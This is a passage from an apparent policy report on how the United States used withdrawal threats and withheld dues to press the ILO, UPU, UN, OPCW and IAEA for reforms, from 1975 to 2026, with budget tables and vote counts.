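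The improvement did not last. In 1974 the Conference condemned Israel for racism and for violating union rights, although no ILO expert body had examined the charges. In June 1975 it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as an observer, and the American delegates walked out. The AFL-CIO then refused to support any further payment of dues until the government gave notice of withdrawal. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the UN Secretary-General that Meany was "up in arms". Beigbeder (1979) notes in *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization* that Kissinger himself opposed leaving.

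President Gerald Ford approved the notice in October. Connor (1975), in *Future Relations with the International Labor Organization (ILO)*, passed on his decision with a memorandum by Labor Secretary John Dunlop. Dunlop thought a notice might make the ILO more open to reform, and pointed out that it was the only way to set a date when US dues would end. But he warned that other members might think the United States was bluffing, and that a country about to leave would have less influence.

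Kissinger sent the letter on November 5, 1975, starting the two-year notice period. He made four complaints: governments controlled many of the worker and employer delegates, the ILO condemned abuses in some countries and ignored them in others, the Conference condemned countries without following the ILO's own procedures, and it spent too much time on political disputes that belonged elsewhere. Carter's *International Labor Organization Statement by the President* (1977) quotes Kissinger's assurance that the United States "does not desire to leave the ILO". The notice was meant to open negotiations, unlike the 2025 notices to WHO and UNESCO.

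### Why the notice failed

The Ford administration wanted to encourage reform, but the House of Representatives preferred to punish the ILO and in April 1976 refused to provide $25 million for 18 months of dues. The last real chance for a settlement was the June 1977 Conference. According to *The United States and the ILO*, a British government paper, Washington wanted the Conference to end the ILO's follow-up on the 1974 resolution against Israel, to change Article 17 of the Conference's rules so that the ILO could screen out political resolutions that bypassed its procedures, and to make progress on the ILO's structure.

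It obtained almost none of this. The screening proposal received 134 votes in favor and two against, but it failed because the 219 abstentions did not count towards the quorum. The Conference's yearly report on countries that had broken labor standards failed in the same way, with 137 votes in favor, none against and 197 abstentions. That report criticized eight countries, including the Soviet Union, and set aside Arab accusations against Israel. Beigbeder attributes both defeats to the socialist and Arab states and most of the developing countries. The two years of notice did bring some improvement, because Western delegations coordinated better and other members introduced fewer political resolutions.

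The decision then fell to President Jimmy Carter. The secretary of state and the national security adviser wanted to give the ILO another year. The labor and commerce secretaries wanted to leave, as did the AFL-CIO and the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business association, which represented American employers at the ILO. Beigbeder cites press reports that Carter needed their support for his energy bill and the Panama Canal treaties. Carter announced the withdrawal on November 1, 1977. His *International Labor Organization Statement on the Termination of U.S. Membership* (1977) gave the lack of corrective measures as the reason and said the United States was ready to return.

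American domestic politics made the threat credible but also hard to call off. The AFL-CIO supplied the American worker delegate, so the government could not take full part in the ILO without the federation. Meany had less reason than Kissinger to accept a partial concession. Nine European governments, Japan and the Pope asked Carter to stay, but they could not change the unions' position.

### What the exit cost the ILO

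The exit removed $42.3 million of the $169 million the ILO had planned to spend in 1978–79. The ILO cut its spending by $36.6 million and asked the other members for the remaining $5.7 million. By June 1978 thirty governments had given about $6.7 million, including $1 million each from Iraq and Japan, which replaced about 16 percent of the lost money.

The ILO abolished 110 of its roughly 2,600 posts, ended a well-regarded series of publications on labor law, reduced its regional services and postponed meetings. The falling dollar then strained its finances further, because the ILO set its budget in dollars but paid many of its costs in Swiss francs. Beigbeder estimates that it needed another $22.5 million to maintain the real value of its budget, more than half of what it lost when the United States left.

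The United States saved its dues but lost its vote and its permanent seat on the Governing Body. It still gave about $250,000 to one of the ILO's technical programs. Beigbeder found no evidence that the Soviet Union had gained undue influence while the United States was away. He also saw no effect on other UN agencies, although the withdrawal was partly meant as a warning to them. In a later dispute, UNESCO's members adopted the 1983 budget despite an American vote against it, which supports this second finding.

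### What the ILO changed

Many of the changes came after the United States left. In June 1978 Libya and Syria proposed another resolution condemning Israel, which failed for lack of a quorum, as the American proposals had a year earlier. Most Western delegates abstained, as did those of Mexico, Venezuela, Zaire and Ivory Coast. In 1979 the Conference allowed secret ballots at the request of 90 delegates or the chair of one of the three groups, so that worker and employer delegates could vote without their governments finding out how they voted.

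| Complaint in 1975 | When the United States left in 1977 | By its return in 1980, or soon after |
|---|---|---|
| Governments controlled worker and employer delegates | The ILO still accepted these delegates | Secret ballots gave delegates more freedom, but governments could still choose them |
| The ILO ignored abuses in some countries | The Conference had just failed to adopt a report that criticized the Soviet Union | The ILO was investigating several countries, including the Soviet Union |
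| The Conference condemned countries without due process | The screening proposal had failed | Members had made progress on the screening rule, but due process still concerned the United States in 1985 |
| Political disputes took up the Conference's time | The 1974 resolution on Israel was still in force, and the PLO had observer status | A new resolution on Israel failed in 1978, and nobody proposed one in 1979 |

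The United States rejoined in February 1980. In *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*, Carter (1980) credited the improvements to a majority of the ILO's members and said that American unions and employers supported the return. The AFL-CIO had dropped its opposition, and the US Council of the International Chamber of Commerce had replaced the US Chamber of Commerce on the employers' side, so part of the change was within the United States rather than at the ILO.

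Allen writes that many specialists in international labor thought the withdrawal had succeeded. He considers it a catalyst, partly because it led the Western European governments to work together to get the United States back. But the United States had also begun to prepare better for ILO meetings, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from its absence. After its return, Washington set clearer objectives and consulted more closely with unions and employers, according to GAO's *Sustaining Improved U.S. Participation in the International Labor Organization Requires New Approaches* (1984), but it could have done both without leaving.

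Beigbeder was more doubtful, and argued that a conference that had rejected a resolution for lack of a quorum could pass a similar one the next year. He was right that this change was weak, since no new rule prevented political resolutions. The secret ballot lasted longer, and in 1983 delegates used it to defeat an Arab resolution against Israel and to vote on the yearly report on labor standards.

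Williams (2020) argues in a history dissertation, *The Will to Develop Isn't Enough*, that the exit renewed American control over the ILO but left the organization weaker. He writes that a new Director-General met the American demands, but Francis Blanchard held the post from 1973 to 1989. UNESCO made few management reforms until its members had replaced the Director-General. The ILO's changes were mostly in how delegates voted, which may be why they didn't require a new leader.

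The ILO case is therefore a partial success. Over two years of notice and more than two years outside the organization, the United States obtained a new voting procedure, more even scrutiny of labor abuses and a calmer Conference. It did not obtain its main structural demand, that only independent unions and employers should represent their countries. Most members could not have met that demand without losing their own delegates.

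### Unpaid dues in 2026

The United States is still a member of the ILO but has stopped paying its dues, as part of a wider withholding of money from the UN system. On May 29, 2026, it owed 257 million Swiss francs ($328 million), according to The Straits Times' *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* (2026). Hindustan Times' *UN agency blocks Trump official's appointment over US arrears* (2026) breaks this down into 173 million francs for 2024 and 2025 and nearly 84 million for 2026. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration’s Abandonment of the ILO Harms Workers* (2026) still put the debt at roughly $300 million, which suggests Washington paid little or nothing over the summer.

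An ILO member loses its vote when its arrears reach two years' dues, and the American debt for 2024 and 2025 was at or near that limit. If the United States pays nothing more in 2026, its dues for that year will also become arrears in January 2027. It would then owe 257 million francs, against a limit of about 170 million. To keep its vote, it would have to pay roughly 87 million francs ($111 million) before the end of 2026.

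The ILO has put some pressure on the United States in return. It normally gives the post of Deputy Director-General to an American, and in April it appointed Sheng Li, a US Labor Department official. In June the Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, rescinded the appointment because the United States had still not paid its arrears. Three diplomats told Reuters that the ILO was asking for at least $50 million, though the ILO denied giving an ultimatum. Paying $50 million would not be enough to protect the US vote in 2027.

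Estimates of the job losses vary. The ILO's reform plans would cut about 120 posts by 2029, and several hundred more if it needs further savings. A staff member told Reuters that the 120 posts could be cut as early as January 2027, because the ILO would be 27 million francs short if members did not pay their arrears by September. Fakti's *Some staff of the International Labor Organization are being cut*, citing the Swiss newspaper Le Temps, puts the cuts at up to 350 of more than 1,600 posts in Geneva. But Agence France-Presse counts 1,175 staff there, so the two figures must be based on different definitions of the Geneva workforce.

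In April, members owed a total of 467 million francs, about half of the ILO's budget of 926 million francs. Unpaid dues may now threaten more jobs than the ILO cut after the 1977 exit. The ILO had two years' warning of that exit and could plan a budget without American money, but in 2026 it has to plan without knowing whether the United States will pay.

The US Chamber of Commerce favored leaving the ILO in 1977, but in September 2026 ten US trade associations asked the Trump administration to resume its support for the organization (Singsit, 2026, *US trade associations urge Trump to restore ILO funding*).

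### How terminal dues work

The UPU, founded in 1874, sets the rules under which national postal services deliver each other's mail. Terminal dues are the payments that the sending country's postal service makes to the one that delivers the item. The UPU's members set the rates together, with lower rates for mail from poorer countries. China still benefited from these lower rates after its online sellers had begun to ship very large numbers of small packets to the United States.

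Suppose, using invented figures, that a seller in Shenzhen and a seller in Chicago each send a 200-gram packet to a customer in Ohio. The Chinese seller pays China Post $3.00. China Post keeps $1.70 for collecting the packet and flying it to the United States, and pays the US Postal Service $1.30 in terminal dues. The Postal Service spends $2.50 on delivery, so it loses $1.20. The Chicago seller pays $4.00, a dollar more, although the packet travels a much shorter distance.

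If the United States can set its own rate, it might charge China Post 70 percent of the domestic price, or $2.80. If China Post passes on the whole increase, the result is:

| | Old terminal dues | Rate set by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese seller's postage | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| Payment from China Post to the US Postal Service | $1.30 | $2.80 |
| US Postal Service's delivery cost | $2.50 | $2.50 |
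| US Postal Service's gain or loss | −$1.20 | +$0.30 |
| Chicago seller's postage | $4.00 | $4.00 |

Under the old system, the Postal Service's gains on outbound mail far exceeded its losses on inbound mail. 24/7 Wall St.'s *US set to abandon international postal union after 144 years* (2019) cites an estimate that it lost $308 million on single inbound letters and packets from 2010 to 2014, or about $62 million a year. Including outbound mail, it made about $710 million. The system mainly hurt American sellers who competed with cheap imports, so the dispute was as much about trade as about the Postal Service's finances.

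### From notice to settlement

In August 2018 President Trump ordered his officials to seek postal rates that did not favor foreign senders and that fully covered the Postal Service's costs. In October the government gave the UPU a year's notice that the United States would leave on October 17, 2019, unless the rates changed.

The UPU would normally have considered new rates at its Congress in August 2020 and applied them from January 2022. According to Post & Parcel's *Getting to grips with international postal rates*, the UPU's Council of Administration decided to move faster because several countries besides the United States had complained that the rates didn't cover their costs. By June 2019, 128 members, two-thirds of the total, had consented to an Extraordinary Congress in Geneva that September.

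PARCEL's *The UPU and You* describes the three proposals before members. Option A would have sped up rate increases that members had already agreed to. Option B would have let every country immediately set its own rates for incoming packets, up to the price of domestic post. Option C would also have let countries set their own rates, but gradually.

The United States preferred Option B. Its delegation, led by the White House trade adviser Peter Navarro, also offered to accept a version in which only the United States would set its own rates immediately, while the other countries took five years. On the first day, September 24, members rejected Option B in a secret ballot by 78 votes to 57, with nine abstentions, according to CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019). Negotiators worked late into that evening.

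The next day members adopted a compromise, Option V, by acclamation. It lets countries set rates based on their domestic prices, with limits on how much the rates can rise each year. The new system began on July 1, 2020, according to the UPU's *Factsheet* (2019). The National Association of Letter Carriers (NALC), a US postal workers' union, called the terms a "carve out" for the United States. The United States could set its own rates by July 2020, but other countries could do the same for mail from the United States. Other members would move to the new system over five years. The compromise was very close to the second choice Navarro had brought to Geneva, and the United States stayed in the UPU.

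### Why the postal threat worked, and who paid

The American demand on the Universal Postal Union was narrow, and members could meet it in stages. They could give the United States higher rates first, limit the yearly increases and allow themselves five years to adjust. The ILO's members could not meet the American demands in stages, because a conference can't follow due process for one member and ignore it for the rest.

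The deadline also mattered because it came before the UPU's next regular Congress, so members had to choose between holding a special meeting and letting the United States leave under the old rates. One year was enough because they only had to agree on prices, while two years was too short to change how a majority of ILO delegates voted.

Many other members also wanted change. The 57 votes for Option B came from far more countries than the United States could have pressed on its own, and Post & Parcel's *UPU member countries reject option B on remuneration rates* (2019) quotes Navarro as saying that everyone in the room knew the system was "broken". According to the UPU, its head, Bishar Hussein, told reporters after the settlement that the deal had averted the possible exit of one member "and, of course, many other disappointed countries". The American threat probably made the reform come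 sooner and go further than it would have otherwise.

The US threat to leave the UPU was credible, but leaving would have hurt the United States too. It planned to negotiate separate agreements with other countries if it left, and it had left UNESCO only nine months before the Congress. But NALC opposed an exit because it would have put $2.6 billion a year in international mail revenue at risk, along with the roughly $600 million profit that came from it. Merchants would also have needed other ways to ship abroad. Other postal services would have had to agree new terms for every packet they sent to the United States. The governments that voted in Geneva would therefore have been harmed themselves by refusing a settlement, unlike those that admitted Palestine to UNESCO in 2011.

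The settlement let the UPU keep its largest packet market without cutting its budget, and the cost fell on users of the post. Sellers in China and other countries with low rates faced higher postage, and American customers probably paid part of it through higher prices. The deal also let other countries raise their charges on packets from the United States, which exposed American exporters to higher postage. The main beneficiaries were American sellers who competed with imported goods and the Postal Service, which had been delivering some packets at a loss.

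## United States dues withheld to obtain UN reforms, 2025–2026

The United States would lose its Security Council veto if it left the UN, so in 2025 and 2026 it stayed a member but stopped paying most of its dues and offered some of the money in return for reforms. It also fell behind on payments to the ILO and to the nuclear and chemical weapons inspection agencies.

### From nothing to $725 million

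The United States paid nothing towards the UN regular budget in 2025, according to Yeo (2026), who heads the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American support of the UN. The administration also took back $2 billion that Congress had appropriated for dues and voluntary contributions. By the end of the year, the US owed the regular budget more than $2 billion, or 95 percent of all members' arrears.

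On December 30, 2025, the General Assembly adopted a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026. The budget was $270 million smaller than the year before, the largest cut in the UN's history, and abolished about 2,900 posts. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) puts the cut at 15 percent, but $270 million is about 7 percent of the 2025 budget, so the higher figure probably describes an earlier proposal or one part of the budget. The United States is assessed 22 percent of dues, so its share of the saving is about $59 million a year.

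Early in 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". In February the United States paid $160 million, and President Trump signed a spending law that, according to Yeo, covered nearly all of the year's dues. After that, the administration was withholding money that Congress had provided.

In April the United States sent diplomats in Geneva and New York two notes that made part of its 2026 dues conditional on nine reforms. On August 4 the State Department told Congress that it would pay $725 million. Some Republicans objected that the UN had not done enough about staffing and that the plan was too soft on the agency for Palestinian refugees, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026).

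The UN received the $725 million on September 15, a few days after $102 million for peacekeeping, according to The Straits Times' *US pays $926 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*. The headline figure is in Singapore dollars. China also paid late, sending $641 million of the $690 million it owed for 2026 on September 1. In *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames both countries for the shortage.

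### What the payment did for the American vote

Under Article 19, the debt limit for 2027 is a member's combined dues for 2025 and 2026. American dues to the regular budget were about $818 million for 2025 (22 percent of $3.72 billion) and $767 million for 2026, or $1,585 million in total. At the end of April the United States owed $2,037 million, $452 million over the limit. The $725 million payment reduced the debt to $1,312 million.

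Article 19 also counts peacekeeping dues, for which the figures are rougher. The UN put the American peacekeeping debt at $2.2 billion in May, while ABC News reported $3 billion in August, perhaps because new bills had gone out after the UN's peacekeeping year started in July. The table uses the higher figure and an estimate of two years' peacekeeping dues, which is twice the 2025–26 bill of $1,408 million.

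| Millions of dollars | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt before the September payments | 2,037 | about 3,000 | about 5,040 |
| Paid in September | 725 | 102 | 827 |
| Debt afterwards | 1,312 | about 2,900 | about 4,210 |
| Two years' dues | 1,585 | about 2,820 | about 4,400 |

On these figures, the United States was well over the limit before it paid and about $190 million under it afterwards. With the lower peacekeeping figure, it would have been just under the limit even before September, which is hard to reconcile with the UN's statement that the payments had removed a real risk to the American vote. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reported that Eugene Chen, a former UN official, expected in August that the United States would lose its vote in January unless it paid more than the $725 million. The narrow margin may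 explain his prediction.

The payment protects the US vote for only a year. If dues stay the same in 2027 and the United States pays nothing, it will owe the regular budget $2,079 million in January 2028, above the $1,534 million limit for keeping its vote. To stay below the limit, it would have to pay a little over $545 million during 2027. Ronny Patz, who studies UN finance at the German institute IDOS, said that a large payment would get the UN through the year but with no reserves.

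The United States says it owes much less than the UN claims. One reason is that a 1994 law caps the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25 percent, according to the State Department's inspector general, while the UN charges 26.14 percent. The gap adds about $61 million a year to the debt the UN claims, even when the United States pays everything it thinks it owes. Another $153.4 million of that debt consists of what the State Department calls "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council.

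### The nine conditions

Press accounts name five of the nine reforms. The Standard's *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* lists them, citing the development news agency Devex, which obtained the notes. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, adds some detail. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that a fuller version of the document had 11 points.

| Demand | Position by September 2026 |
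|---|---|
| Replace the staff pension, which guarantees a set benefit, with a partly American-style retirement plan | The Assembly had started a process to modernize the pension fund in December 2025, before the notes; no new plan reported |
| End long-distance business-class travel for mid-level professionals and some senior staff | The 2026 budget cut travel spending; no ban reported |
| Cut more senior posts | Guterres announced cuts in May 2026, to be made over two years |
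| Reduce "long-standing, ineffective" peacekeeping missions by 10 percent | Missions had already lost 15 percent of their budgets in 2025; no further cut reported |
| End single-donor trust funds in the Secretary-General's office | No change reported |

The clearest progress is on cutting senior posts, which TRT Afrika's *UN chief pushes leadership cuts, urges states to pay dues* reported, but Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to make most of the cuts. The United States still paid $725 million, although according to Exame this counted towards its 2025 dues, and the notes had offered money for 2026. Neither side seems to have carried out the exchange as written. An American official said in August that any payment would depend on continued reform.

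Guterres could not have delivered the whole list alone. Yeo points out that many reforms, including a new pension plan, need the Assembly's approval. But a Secretary-General can largely decide for himself to refuse money from a single donor for his own office. UNESCO's staff had much less power in 2011, when only a vote by the members could have met the American terms.

Congress also set conditions but obtained less. It required the State Department to sign agreements guaranteeing US auditors timely access to financial data from every international organization that receives American funds. By June 2026 the department had not signed one with any UN body.

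### China's trust fund

A diplomatic source told Devex that the American demand about trust funds was aimed at the UN Peace and Development Trust Fund. China set up the fund in 2016 with $200 million, has renewed it until 2030, and is its only donor. The demand has little to do with saving money. The fund has paid for more than 200 projects, including training for peacekeepers and support for mediation in Liberia and Nigeria, and Exame links its projects to the Belt and Road Initiative.

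The United States was thus withholding dues it owed to the whole membership in order to remove influence that China had bought with an earmarked gift. China's fund can't provide as much leverage as dues. If the $200 million covered the first ten years, China was spending about $20 million a year, while the United States was withholding its entire 2026 bill of $767 million.

There is a good case for the reform itself. The Global Observatory's *Reforming the UN Won't Get the US to Pay* (2026) argues that trust funds run on donors' preferences make the UN perform worse and undercut the priorities its members have agreed on, and it recommends that the UN set standards for these funds. But the American version covers only the Secretary-General's office, which houses China's fund. In 2024 the United States gave the UN system $11 billion in voluntary contributions, while China gave $265 million.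 Donors restrict how most of this kind of money can be used, so a system-wide ban on single-donor funds would probably constrain Washington and the European governments far more than Beijing.

### The exit list and the vote on the human rights chief

While withholding dues, the United States also decided in January 2026 to leave 66 international bodies, including the climate panel. Of these, 31 were in the UN system. The stated criterion was that they "operate contrary to US national interests, security, economic prosperity, or sovereignty". An executive order of February 2025 had called for a review within 180 days that would consider whether each body could be reformed, but the results came about five months late.

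The administration mostly did not explain why it chose particular bodies to leave. In *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, Brett Schaefer finds the departures defensible but criticizes the lack of explanation. He wanted a short published assessment of every organization, which could have served as a list of reforms to demand. Without one, the organizations chosen for withdrawal don't know what would bring the United States back, and the rest don't know whether they are safe, although the administration had asked Congress for money for several of them, including the IAEA.

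In July 2026 the United States made a more specific threat, warning that it would reassess its funding and engagement if the General Assembly gave Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, another four years. Türk had criticized Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza, and had called for investigations into deaths in American immigration custody. Members still extended his term by an overwhelming vote on July 24, according to *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning* (Brunnstrom, 2026).

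Members had little to lose by ignoring the warning because Washington was already withholding its share of the Human Rights Council's costs and most of its other dues, which left it few new penalties. Governments that dislike high UN salaries may also want to keep a human rights chief who is willing to criticize large powers. Eleven days after the vote, the State Department notified Congress of the $725 million payment, the largest of the year, so any reassessment that followed the vote did not stop it.

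### Whether withholding produced the reforms

The UN and most of its members regard dues as a legal obligation that a government can't make conditional on getting what it wants, while American officials think the UN has to earn them. Schaefer gives the fullest argument for the American view. He writes that withholding has historically been "the most effective method" of imposing restraint on the UN, and credits it with the $270 million cut, the 2,900 abolished posts, closer oversight of building projects and fewer UN envoys.

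Schaefer's main precedent is the Helms-Biden law of the late 1990s. The United States owed large arrears and was close to losing its vote, and Congress agreed to pay in stages if the UN met listed conditions. Members lowered the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent in 2000, and the United States paid. He concludes that pressure alone is not enough, and that the United States must reward reforms with payment or lose its credibility as a negotiator. The American record in 2026 is mixed by that standard.

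Yeo, who testified at the same hearing, argues that the United States gets more from the UN when it pays its dues. His best example is peacekeeping, where the cost per peacekeeper fell by 18 percent between 2010 and 2015, while the United States was mostly up to date on its payments. Yet he also describes the 2026 budget as a victory for American taxpayers, won in close consultation with the US mission. The two witnesses mostly agree about what changed but disagree about whether the unpaid dues caused it.

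The UN made some of the changes because it was short of cash and had to spend less, not as concessions to the United States. Schaefer lists the 25 percent cut in peacekeeping personnel as something the United States won from the Secretary-General, while Yeo attributes it to missing American money. Yeo's explanation seems more accurate, since the cut would have been hard to avoid with so much money unpaid. The December budget is better evidence for Schaefer, because members voted for it and it included oversight provisions that the United States had asked for. But the UN had been short of cash since at least 2019, and other large payers also wanted savings.

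Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA and was then a candidate for Secretary-General, said in Washington in August that the Geneva Group of large contributors "agree in private with much of what the United States says", and that none of them was offering to cover the American share. According to TASS, he did not find the withholding "illogical", though he added that members should meet their obligation to pay dues. He had a reason to be sympathetic to the American position, since a candidate for Secretary-General needs to avoid an American veto. Still, his point about the other payers is plausible, since the group's 18 members together pay about 63 percent of the regular budget, including the American 22 percent.

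The UN may also have made the wrong concessions. IDOS (2026) reports a view among UN experts and staff that Guterres misread the American threat as a demand for cost cuts, when it was a broader challenge to the UN's role. If they are right, no amount of cost cutting would have satisfied Washington. The State Department may not know what its pressure achieved either. In January 2026 its inspector general found that the bureau in charge had "struggled to identify practical performance indicators" for UN reform.

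Meanwhile the UN made cuts wherever cash ran out. *Multilateral effectiveness in a shifting landscape*, from MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international agencies, calls this "reform by attrition" and warns that it weakens oversight, which Washington says it wants to strengthen. The cuts also damaged an American peace effort in eastern Congo, where the UN force that is supposed to monitor a US-backed ceasefire shrank from nearly 10,500 soldiers at the start of 2025 to about 8,100. Guterres told members that the force would need 1,500 to 2,500 more to do the job.

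## Unpaid dues at the chemical weapons and nuclear inspection agencies

Two agencies that inspect governments also ran short of American money in 2026. The OPCW checks that its 193 members destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. The IAEA checks that some 180 countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Their largest funders have a stake in what the inspectors find, as the governments funding an AI agency would. The United States had used its dues to pressure both agencies before, the IAEA in 1982 and the OPCW in 2002.

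### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997, and in 2000 its members unanimously gave him a second term. Early in 2002 the United States asked him to resign, and he refused. American officials accused him of mismanaging the OPCW's finances and of taking initiatives without consulting members. Bustani had been encouraging Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while Washington was considering war. He believed this was the real reason the United States wanted him to leave, but American officials denied it. The OPCW did have financial problems, but members' late payments had caused many of them.

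The United States paid 22 percent of the dues and let other members know that it might stop paying if Bustani stayed. In March the 41-member Executive Council voted 17 to 5, with 18 abstentions, for a motion of no confidence, which failed because the Council needs two-thirds of all its members to act. Washington then called a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote. On April 22 the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions do not count toward the Conference's two-thirds majority, so the votes of fewer than half the participating states were enough to remove him.

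Bustani appealed to the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international organizations. In July 2003 it ruled his dismissal unlawful. It found the stated reasons vague, and held that international officials would have no independence if member governments could end their fixed terms at will. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term, which ran to 2005, and €50,000 in moral damages. The OPCW paid the compensation, so all its members shared the cost of a dismissal that one of them had led. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had held it for a year when the tribunal ruled.

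The United States got exactly what it asked for within months, without leaving. Members could end the dispute with a single vote to dismiss the director-general, without changing any rule or program, and the ruling came too late to affect the result. But this was a serious concession for an inspection agency, whose head chooses the inspection teams and sends their reports to the members. Nobody can measure how much later directors-general have kept the dismissal in mind when a finding was likely to displease a major contributor.

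### The OPCW's shortfall in November 2026

Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat who became Director-General in July 2026, told the Conference on November 23 that members had not paid about €20 million of that year's dues, roughly a quarter of the budget (TASS, 2026). The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) puts the budget at €83 million and reports that the OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve. By October, the United States had paid only 20 percent of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to Gregory Koblentz, a chemical weapons specialist at George Mason University.

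If the United States paid nothing more before the Conference, it owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the missing money. Other members owed the remaining €6.4 million. The reserve could have covered that amount, so the American debt probably turned an ordinary delay into a crisis.

The OPCW was used to late payment. OPCW (2023), a report by its financial advisers, shows that it had collected 52.8 percent of that year's dues by mid-2022 and 60.5 percent by mid-2023. The advisers expected it might have to draw on its reserve even in 2023. In 2026 the reserve could cover about five weeks of spending, while the shortfall equaled nearly three months of spending. The Russian news site Life.ru reports in *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (2026) that the OPCW had received less than 65 percent of the dues by October, only slightly more than it had collected by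 mid-2023.

Dallafior told every division to pause operational work from December 1 and review its plans for 2027. She also warned that planned operations would have to stop on January 1 unless the arrears were paid very soon, because the OPCW could otherwise fail to meet its financial obligations, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). Coverage of the Conference's last days, including Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*, does not mention any American payment.

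The pause affects work in Syria at a critical stage. Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities have found large quantities of chemical weapons that it had hidden. In June 2026 Syria corrected its official declaration, adding a production plant, two storage sites and munitions, according to *إسبانيا تقدم 300 ألف يورو لدعم عمل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية*, a report by the Syrian state news agency SANA. The OPCW restored Syria's membership rights in July, and its inspectors have since verified the destruction of the first missile from the old stockpile. A long pause would leave other munitions in place, although Syria is willing to give them up.

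Koblentz told Reuters that the shortage would also prevent new investigations, such as those into Russia's use of chemical weapons in Ukraine and Sudan's production and use of them. The United States has accused both governments of using such weapons, so its unpaid dues would hinder investigations that it wants the OPCW to carry out.

### Why the autumn gifts did not help

Several European governments gave the OPCW extra money in the months before the pause:

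| Donor | Announced in 2026 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | September | €585,000 | Syria missions |
| Denmark | November | more than €800,000 | Syria missions |
| Spain | November | €350,000 | €300,000 for Syria missions, €50,000 for training in Latin America and the Caribbean |
| Germany | November | €1.4 million | Syria missions |

The British and Danish figures come from Arab News' *Denmark commits over $895,000 to disarm Syria’s chemical weapons program*, and the German one from Hadawe (2026), *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*. SANA quotes the OPCW's statement on how Spain divided its gift. The Syria money goes to the OPCW's Trust Fund for Syria Missions. El Balad (2026), an Egyptian news site, reports that the German and Spanish gifts were reserved for such funds and did not cover the general budget gap.

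The four governments gave a total of about €3.1 million for Syria. Because of the restrictions on it, the money covered none of the shortfall, and it would have covered only about 15 percent without them. It didn't keep the Syria missions going either. In her email to staff, Dallafior listed deployments to Syria among the activities "partly funded through voluntary contributions" that she would pause.

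A mission with enough money in its trust fund may still be unable to leave if the general budget is short. As a hypothetical example, suppose a mission to Syria costs €200,000, with the trust fund paying €120,000 for travel, security and equipment and the general budget paying €80,000 for inspectors and laboratory work. A gift of €1.2 million would pay the trust fund's share of ten missions, but none could leave if the general budget had no money for inspectors. The OPCW would need the donors' agreement to charge the whole cost to the trust fund, and the same gift would then pay for only six missions.

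The donors had good reasons to restrict their gifts. An unrestricted gift would in effect have paid part of the American bill and might have made Washington less likely to pay. The Syria work was also the easiest for their own parliaments to support. Germany had already signed over €2 million for it in December 2025, according to the German Federal Foreign Office.

The Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* quotes Tammy Bruce, the deputy US ambassador to the UN, telling the Security Council that her government "echoes the calls" for voluntary contributions to the Syria mission. The United States also belongs to a group of governments that helps Syria plan the destruction of its chemical weapons, so it was supporting the mission diplomatically while its unpaid dues helped to stop it.

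### Israel's credentials at the IAEA, 1982–83

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Many IAEA members wanted to punish Israel for attacking a site that the agency inspected. At the General Conference in September 1982, a proposal to suspend Israel's rights as a member fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Israel's opponents then challenged its delegation's credentials, the papers that entitle a delegation to speak and vote, because rejecting them took only a simple majority. The Conference rejected the credentials by 41 votes to 39.

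The American delegation walked out. The Reagan administration suspended US participation in the IAEA and withheld its dues, then about a quarter of the agency's budget, while it reconsidered its membership. In December Congress prohibited further payments until the agency's Board of Governors certified that Israel could participate fully.

The IAEA could meet this condition easily, because the Conference had rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation at one session and Israel had never stopped being a member. In February 1983 the Director General, Hans Blix, confirmed to the Board that Israel still had full rights, and the United States came back. No government had to reverse its vote, and the Conference accepted Israel's credentials that autumn. UNESCO had no similar solution in 2011, because its members had admitted Palestine permanently.

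The dispute did the IAEA little harm, since the suspension lasted only about five months and inspections continued. The United States may have gained more outside the agency. In October 1982 Secretary of State George Shultz warned that the United States would leave the UN General Assembly and withhold payments if the Assembly excluded Israel. The Assembly set aside the challenge to Israel by a large majority. The walkout in Vienna a few weeks earlier probably made his warning more credible.

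### Two late payers at the IAEA in 2026

On June 8, 2026, the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the IAEA would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. Those obligations probably include inspections as well as salaries and contracts. The IAEA's standard agreement with a state without nuclear weapons gives it both the right and the duty to apply safeguards there. If it cancels inspections for lack of money, it therefore fails the states that agreed to them, most of which have paid.

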